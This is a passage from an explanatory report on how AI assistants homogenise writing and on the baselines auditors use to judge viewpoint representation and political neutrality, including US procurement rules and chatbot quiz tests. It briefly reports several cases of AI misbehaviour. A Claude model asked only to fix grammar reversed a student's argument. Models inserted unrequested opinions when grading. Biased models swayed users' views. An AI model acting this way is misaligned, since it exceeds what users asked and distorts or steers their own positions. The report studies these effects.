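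The study began with Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts written since 2018. Variance fell in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the abstracts had been growing more alike before then, and the amount of AI-written news didn't predict the change in news articles, so ChatGPT may not be the only cause.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report that this reduced the variance by 21% to 50%. Variance is based on squared differences, so these figures correspond to a fall of 11% to 29% in the standard deviation, which is closer to what a reader might notice. The effect depended on the model and the request. Of the 12 combinations in the paper's main table, ten showed a significant fall, though one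 fall was slightly smaller than the reported range. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23%.

The second study tested whether software could still infer an author's age, gender, politics or personality after a model had rewritten the text. On a scale from 0 to 1, its performance fell by 0.05 to 0.09, depending on the trait, but stayed above chance. The errors were skewed, and the software more often labelled Republican politicians as Democrats. The researchers trained the software on the original texts, so part of the decline may reflect unfamiliar wording rather than lost information. Some authors may also be glad to be harder to identify.

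In the third study, the researchers examined links between particular words and traits. They describe several links as weakened because they were no longer statistically significant after rewriting, but some of these had barely changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use went from 0.064 to 0.055, which is little evidence that rewriting erased it.

### When people want standard prose

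Many people ask an assistant for help because they want their writing to look conventional. Someone who applies for a job in a second language may gain more from standard prose than they lose in individuality. Sourati and colleagues found that average complexity rose while variance fell, so some of the narrowing could come from simpler writing becoming more complex. An auditor should count a change to standard English as a fault if the user asked only for a spelling check, but not if the user asked for standard English.

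Choices that suit each writer can still add up to a loss for everyone. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe this with a mathematical model. Each writer has a preferred style r, the assistant has a style q, and λ is the strength of the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. Over time, the writer's style approaches

(1 − λ)r + λq

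Suppose that without the assistant, one writer uses contractions in 80% of possible places and another in 20%, while the assistant uses them in 10%. With λ at 0.5, each writer moves halfway towards the assistant, to 45% and 15%, and the gap between them falls from 60 points to 30. If the developer keeps retraining the assistant on what these writers produce, the shared style changes but the gap stays at 30 points. Personalised assistants can preserve more of the difference.

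Thejaswi and colleagues then let writers choose how far to conform. Each writer benefits from clear, conventional prose but ignores the value of their distinctive style to others, so writers may conform more than is best for the group. This conclusion depends on how much readers value variety, which the researchers assume rather than measure.

### Whether narrower style means narrower content

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserves a text's core meaning, because 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to the originals. Four of the researchers also compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites and found almost no differences in meaning. But 20 stories is a small sample, and embedding similarity can stay high even when the meaning is reversed, as Wright and colleagues showed with a statement and its negation.

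In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found larger changes. They had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models made larger changes than the students did and moved the essays in a common direction, while the students' changes went in different directions. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages. A Claude model told to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages.

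Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Among those who used it to generate much of their text, essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common. This doesn't prove that the model changed anyone's position, because participants decided how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

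Varied wording can also hide narrow content. In the study of teaching materials, the average embedding similarity was 27% to 50% higher for the models' essay feedback than for human feedback. When the researchers masked superficial variation, the gap widened to 48–59%. Requests for students to elaborate or write more appeared in 28% of the models' comments, compared with 18% of teachers' comments. Requests to consider what their ideas implied or to connect ideas across the essay were less common in the models' comments than in teachers'.

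## What counts as a fair baseline

Anyone who reports that an assistant gives a view too little space has some idea of how much would be enough. Many audits use the share of people who hold the view. The argument for this standard, proportional representation, has three premises:

- There is a relevant population.
- Auditors can find out what that population thinks.
- An assistant's answers should express views in the proportions in which the population holds them.

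### Whose views

An assistant has no equivalent of an electoral roll to define whose views its answers should be compared with. When someone in Ghana asks in English about assisted dying, the relevant population might be Ghanaians, English speakers, the assistant's users or everyone alive. Counting only the users would leave out people who don't use the assistant but whose lives it describes to others.

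The choice matters because no single set of proportions can match populations that disagree. Total variation distance gives the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into another:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose one country splits 80/20 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 30/70. The distance between them is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. An assistant that says yes with probability m is |0.8 − m| from the first country and |m − 0.3| from the second. These distances add to at least 0.5, so the assistant is at least 0.25 from one of the countries. The best compromise is 55/45, which is 0.25 from each. If the first country has nine times as many people, weighting by population gives 75/25, which is 0.05 from the larger country and 0.45 from the smaller one.

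An assistant could avoid this by answering according to the user's country, but the same conflict exists among groups within each country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still produces a 50/50 split overall, so its distance from the whole population is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6.

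### What people think, and whether answers should follow it

Surveys cover a limited number of questions, and people can't choose an answer that the survey doesn't offer. Surveys are also least precise about small groups. A sample of 1,000 includes about 50 people from a group that makes up 5% of the population. If 60% of those 50 hold a view, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. An auditor who treats the 60% as exact could blame the assistant for a gap that comes from sampling error.

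The third premise has some appeal, because a company that gives some people's opinions more than their share is using its influence over everyone else. But someone who asks about a dispute usually wants to know the reasons on each side, and a proportional answer may have no room for them. A view that 5% of people hold would get ten words of a 200-word answer. Proportions are also irrelevant to many factual questions, such as the boiling point of water.

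### Six alternatives

Giving every view equal space suits a user who wants to compare arguments, since an argument doesn't improve when more people accept it. But each side's share depends on how the auditor divides up the views. Three of the five positions on the voting age used earlier would lower it for some people or elections, so lowering the age gets 60% of the space. If the auditor merges those three into one, lowering the age gets a third.

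A guaranteed minimum protects small groups while still giving larger groups more space. Suppose each of the five positions gets 10% of the answer and the other half is divided according to the survey. The 5% of people who want to raise the age to 21 would get 12.5%, and the 40% who want to keep it at 18 would get 30%. It is hard to decide which groups qualify. OvertonBench found 13 opinion groups on gay conversion therapy, so a 10% minimum for each would add up to 130% of the answer.

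Weighting views by evidence or expert agreement protects users from popular mistakes. It also stops an assistant from treating the amount of text behind a claim as a sign of its truth. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes custom chatbots that drew on fringe physics papers. According to the paper, non-specialists would have no reason to doubt the chatbots' fluent, detailed answers. But evidence can't settle what people should value, and somebody has to decide who counts as an expert.

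The user's own community is often the most useful baseline. Someone who asks what to bring to a funeral probably wants to know the custom where they live. But the assistant has to guess which community that is, and may then treat its members as all alike. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) points out that people with the same demographic profile can differ in education, media use and economic circumstances. The user may also want to hear from outside their community.

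Existing media, such as search results or Wikipedia, show what people might have read without the assistant, which is why Wright and colleagues compared models with Google. But a match would show only that the assistant was no narrower than those sources, which may themselves be slanted. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, notes that Reddit, a major source of training data, has a left-leaning user base, and that critics on the right accuse Wikipedia of a similar slant.

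Nobody elected AI companies to tell people how to vote, which is a reason for their assistants to take no side. But taking no side can help whichever side is already stronger. An assistant that appears neutral in conversation may also take sides in other work. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models gave balanced answers to contested questions but took definite positions when they acted as judges. An employer or teacher who used such a model to assess essays would get its opinions without having asked for them.

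### Three test questions

The table applies all seven standards to a settled scientific fact, a moral dispute and a small people's account of its own history.

| Baseline | Do humans cause most of today's global warming? | Should doctors be allowed to help terminally ill people die? | Did Brittany join France freely in 1532? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | Gives denial as much space as its popularity earns | Favours the majority, which differs between countries | Breton accounts nearly disappear in a French or global sample |
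| Equal space | Presents denial as an equal alternative | Works well if people can agree on the list of views | Gives a Breton account full space, whatever its evidence |
| Guaranteed minimum | Reserves space for denial | Keeps less common ethical positions visible | Keeps a Breton account visible |
| Evidence or experts | Gives a clear answer | Settles how existing laws work, but not whether to have one | Settles dates and documents, but depends on which historians count |
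| User's community | Could change the answer to suit the user's politics | Reflects local values and hides others | May give Bretons and Parisians different histories |
| Existing media | Is as good as the sources | Repeats the arguments with the most coverage | Repeats mainly what outsiders have written |
| No side | Withholds an established fact | Leaves the choice to the user | Leaves the better-known account unchallenged |

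Evidence is the best standard for the question about warming. For assisted dying, equal space or a guaranteed minimum works better. The question about Brittany needs both a guaranteed minimum for Breton accounts and a check against the evidence. That evidence may be one-sided, because officials and courts tend to leave more documents than peasants do. A historian who relies on archives may therefore learn more about the state's views than about its subjects' views.

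The three questions also overlap more than they appear to in the table. What happened to patients after a country legalised assisted dying is a factual question, even though whether the law is right is a moral one. Historians can establish the terms of Brittany's union more easily than whether the pressure behind it amounted to force. An auditor would therefore do better to choose a baseline for each claim than for a whole topic. The same answer on assisted dying could then fail on a factual claim, for presenting a false statistic as one side's opinion, and pass on the moral arguments, for setting them out evenly.

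### Which views to admit

All of these baselines except the evidence standard need a filter, or an assistant would have to include every view anyone holds. A filter that is too loose produces false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite clear evidence or consensus for one side. The paper attributes the problem to applying a rule that is fair for opinions to verifiable facts. It also cites research in which false statements swayed audiences even when a fact-check accompanied them, so adding a correction may not be enough.

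A filter that is too strict excludes views that deserve to be included. To reveal both errors, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting viewpoint coverage together with validity, the share of the answer's views that are on the reference list.

Suppose a question has eight views. Five are defensible, with 40%, 25%, 15%, 6% and 2% of the public behind them, and three are unfounded, with 8%, 3% and 1%. An assistant includes every view above some minimum level of support:

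| Minimum support | Views included | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 100% | 63% |
| 5% | 5 | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 3 | 60% | 100% |

No minimum level of popularity would include every defensible view and exclude every unfounded one, because one unfounded view is more popular than two of the defensible ones. If the dispute were about facts, an evidence test would separate the defensible views from the unfounded ones. In a moral dispute, people would disagree about which views are unfounded.

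Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, a view can count as reasonable either because evidence supports it or because enough people hold it. A refuted claim could therefore qualify if a third of a country believes it, while a people of 3,000 in a country of 60 million is too small for its account of its own history to qualify except on evidence. Sorensen and colleagues also allow restrictions imposed from above, for safety for example, so whoever runs the system has the final say over which views are allowed.

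Their definition builds on a long-running debate in political philosophy. John Rawls used "reasonable pluralism" to mean the lasting disagreement among people who reason freely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, nearly all philosophers in this tradition assume that some deep disagreement doesn't come simply from irrationality, prejudice or self-interest. This assumption explains why a society should tolerate disagreement, but it doesn't provide a test that an auditor could apply to a particular view.

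A related dispute is whether to ask people what they accept or to work out what they would accept if they reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes how social contract theorists moved from actual to hypothetical consent. An auditor can check actual opinions more easily, but those opinions include prejudices. Using hypothetical opinions leaves the prejudices out but lets the auditor replace other people's answers with their own.

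Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people on which answers are reasonable rather than which they agree with. Many people who oppose assisted dying would still call support for it reasonable, so this could help small groups whose views others respect, but it would do little for a group that the majority despises. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks for whom a view is supposed to be reasonable, and proposes linking views to social roles. Asked about a hospital's budget, an assistant might say what a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate would each consider important. Users would then know which role an argument comes from, but somebody would still have to choose the roles.

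Which error is more likely depends on the model, the subject and the length of the conversation. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) collected 135,000 answers from three small open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution, varying how sceptical the user seemed. On climate, none of the models shifted towards false balance when the user expressed doubt, and Llama 3.1 nearly tripled its use of phrases that assert the scientific consensus. But on vaccine myths, the same model asserted the consensus slightly less when the user was sceptical. Over five turns of growing pressure on climate, it corrected myths more firmly but stated basic facts less firmly. The single-turn results come mainly from counting phrases, so they may miss subtler changes. Even so, a test that used only one climate question would have been too reassuring.

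### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no assistant can be fully neutral. Moderation and a commitment to tolerance are themselves political positions, and refusing to act can favour the stronger side. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and the developer's intentions are hard to know. People with opinions write the training data and rate the answers, and a model that is neutral on average can still give one user a biased answer because of random sampling.

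"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" argues that developers should still aim for neutrality. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, it treats neutrality as a matter of degree. It proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality and rates each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control.

| Technique | What it involves | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|---|
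| Refusal | Declining to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and similar topics alike | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own leanings | Safety, fairness |
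| System transparency | Publishing a system's known leanings | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality fails only one criterion, but it isn't necessarily the best choice for minority views. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant could give everyone the same slanted answer and still be uniform. Refusing to answer meets the fairness criterion, but they warn that it could keep members of a minority from learning their rights.

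Neutrality through diversity depends on systems that differ in their views. *MillStone* (2025) compared models on contested issues such as whether the United States should keep its one-cent coin. On 26 issues, about a quarter of the total, the models' rates of support differed by less than ten percentage points. On 21 of those issues, nearly all their answers took the same side, so a user who consulted several of these models would often have received the same opinion from each.

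Fisher and colleagues also tested four older models. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels matched those of human annotators about 75% of the time. On political opinions, 99.3% of GPT-4o's own answers were labelled as reasonable pluralism. This label describes the type of answer, so an answer can receive it and still omit some reasonable views.

Researchers turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and decided that a direct answer was best because they considered these rights settled. GPT-4o gave a direct answer 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of its answers. Claude's approach counted as a fault only because of the researchers' decision. Many people would agree that the right not to be enslaved is settled, but fewer would say so of every article in the declaration.

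Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a system's leanings on subjects such as economic and social policy, with separate versions for different countries and languages. They leave open who should decide what goes on it. In the United States, a law requiring the label could conflict with companies' First Amendment right to free speech.

### Neutrality in US government contracts

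The US government has more freedom to set conditions when it is the customer. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) is the official text of an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
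- Ideological neutrality requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's baseline combines an evidence standard for facts with taking no side on everything else. It addresses a real fault, citing, for example, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But its definition of DEI also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Americans disagree about whether racism is systemic, so the order takes a side by treating the concept as part of a dogma. It is unclear whether an assistant would comply if it presented the idea as one view among several.

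The second principle concerns intention and disclosure more than results. A model that leaned heavily to one side because of its training data might comply if nobody had intended the lean. The order also lets vendors meet the principle by publishing their standing instructions, specifications or evaluations. Like the DSA, the order sets no numerical limit. It doesn't specify a reference population or list the views that an answer should include.

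The White House budget office (OMB) put the order into practice with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025). The guidance repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for more, such as the results of tests that use paired prompts on political topics, but the guidance doesn't specify a passing score. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

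Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and they have since applied the principles in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff in May that agencies must enforce both principles. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, moved away from the original wording after companies objected. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA's contract clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually.

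The government kept the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend their use at any time. An assistant that adds a minority's perspective without being asked might fail such a test, although many diversity audits look for this behavior. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, says a formal rulemaking process will follow.

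The Pentagon has stayed closer to the order. In a memo dated 20 October 2026, it called compliance mandatory and provided contract templates for its departments to adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells the same assistant to several agencies may therefore face different definitions of neutrality.

### Seven chatbots on two political quizzes

In autumn 2025, Brookings tested whether political pressure had changed what chatbots say. It compared ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok with two products from conservative social networks, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. Each chatbot took the Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from Pew Research. The researchers asked each question three times in new conversations and used the most common answer. If a chatbot refused, they told it again, up to five times, to choose an option.

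The mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, except that Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test. But Pew's quiz classed Grok as an "establishment liberal". The two quizzes use different questions and define the centre differently, so neither result alone shows that Grok is biased or balanced.

Arya scored as the most conservative chatbot on both quizzes, but its answers to the same question differed 42.5% of the time. In the later Washington Post test, which looked at the arguments chatbots gave, Arya leaned left more often than not. The tests may have used different versions of Arya, but a model may also choose conservative options in a quiz without making conservative arguments in ordinary answers.

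Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative-leaning, yet its quiz answers were left of centre. Many of the cited articles had little to do with the question. An audit of the chatbot's sources would have reached the opposite conclusion from an audit of its answers.

Gemini consistently refused to choose, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much more often than the previous version. Nearly every chatbot rated Democrats and Republicans equally or declined to rate them, but Arya gave Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70. Gemini did best if the standard is taking no side, but the quizzes don't measure which views it would present to someone who asked for an explanation.

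Brookings recommends better safeguards and a shared industry benchmark for political bias. It acknowledges that quizzes oversimplify political beliefs and don't resemble long conversations. A shared benchmark would make results easier to compare, but its designers would first have to agree on which country's political centre to use and how to define it.

### Partial remedies

An auditor who can't justify one baseline can score an assistant against several. Suppose assistant X says yes 75% of the time and assistant Y 50%. The table gives each assistant's total variation distance from the two countries in the earlier example and from an equal split.

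| Baseline | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First country (80/20) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Second country (30/70) | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Equal split (50/50) | 0.25 | 0 |

Y is closer to two of the three countries, but that isn't a reason to call it fairer, because adding another country like the first would produce a tie. Using several baselines is most useful when they agree. If a view is missing from an assistant's answers but appears in surveys, newspapers and the group's own publications, the auditor has a strong case without deciding which source is best. Auditors should list their baselines when they register their plans.

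Another option is to compare an assistant with its own earlier versions. Brookings describes how *The New York Times* put the same political questions to the versions of Grok released in May and July 2025. Answers to more than half of the questions moved to the right, especially those on government and the economy. Measuring this change didn't require a definition of the political centre. But the comparison couldn't show whether the change was an improvement, because the earlier version was not necessarily fair. It would also miss any view that both versions left out.

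Affected groups can also set the standard, as the Breton speakers and historians did in the invented audit. They are more likely than outsiders to notice distortion and to know which events matter. But members of a group disagree, and whoever chooses the panel can favour the group's leaders over its dissenters. Two peoples may also give incompatible accounts of the same war. In that case, each could judge whether an answer states its own account accurately, but neither could veto the other's account.

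Researchers have barely tested this approach. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* reviewed 70 works available by October 2026, and 29 of them met its criteria for a clear goal and a human reference group. Four measured whether answers covered the range of views in a general population, but none did so separately for a country or for a group within a country.

All of these remedies become less reliable as more people use assistants to write. Suppose 30% of human texts on a subject express a view, compared with 10% of an assistant's. If the assistant wrote a third of the texts in the baseline, the view would appear in only about 23% of them. The measured gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 13, although the assistant hadn't improved. In general, if the assistant wrote a share *a* of the baseline, the measured gap is 1 − *a* times the true gap.

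Surveys only partly avoid this problem. Fisher and colleagues cite experiments in which politically biased models changed users' opinions, so an assistant could come to match the public partly by persuading it. Text from before ChatGPT, such as the Goodreads reviews that Majer and colleagues used, is free of this influence but can't cover newer disputes. If an assistant looks skewed compared with text from 2021 but representative compared with text from 2026, the auditor still has to find out whether public opinion changed or the assistant influenced the newer text.
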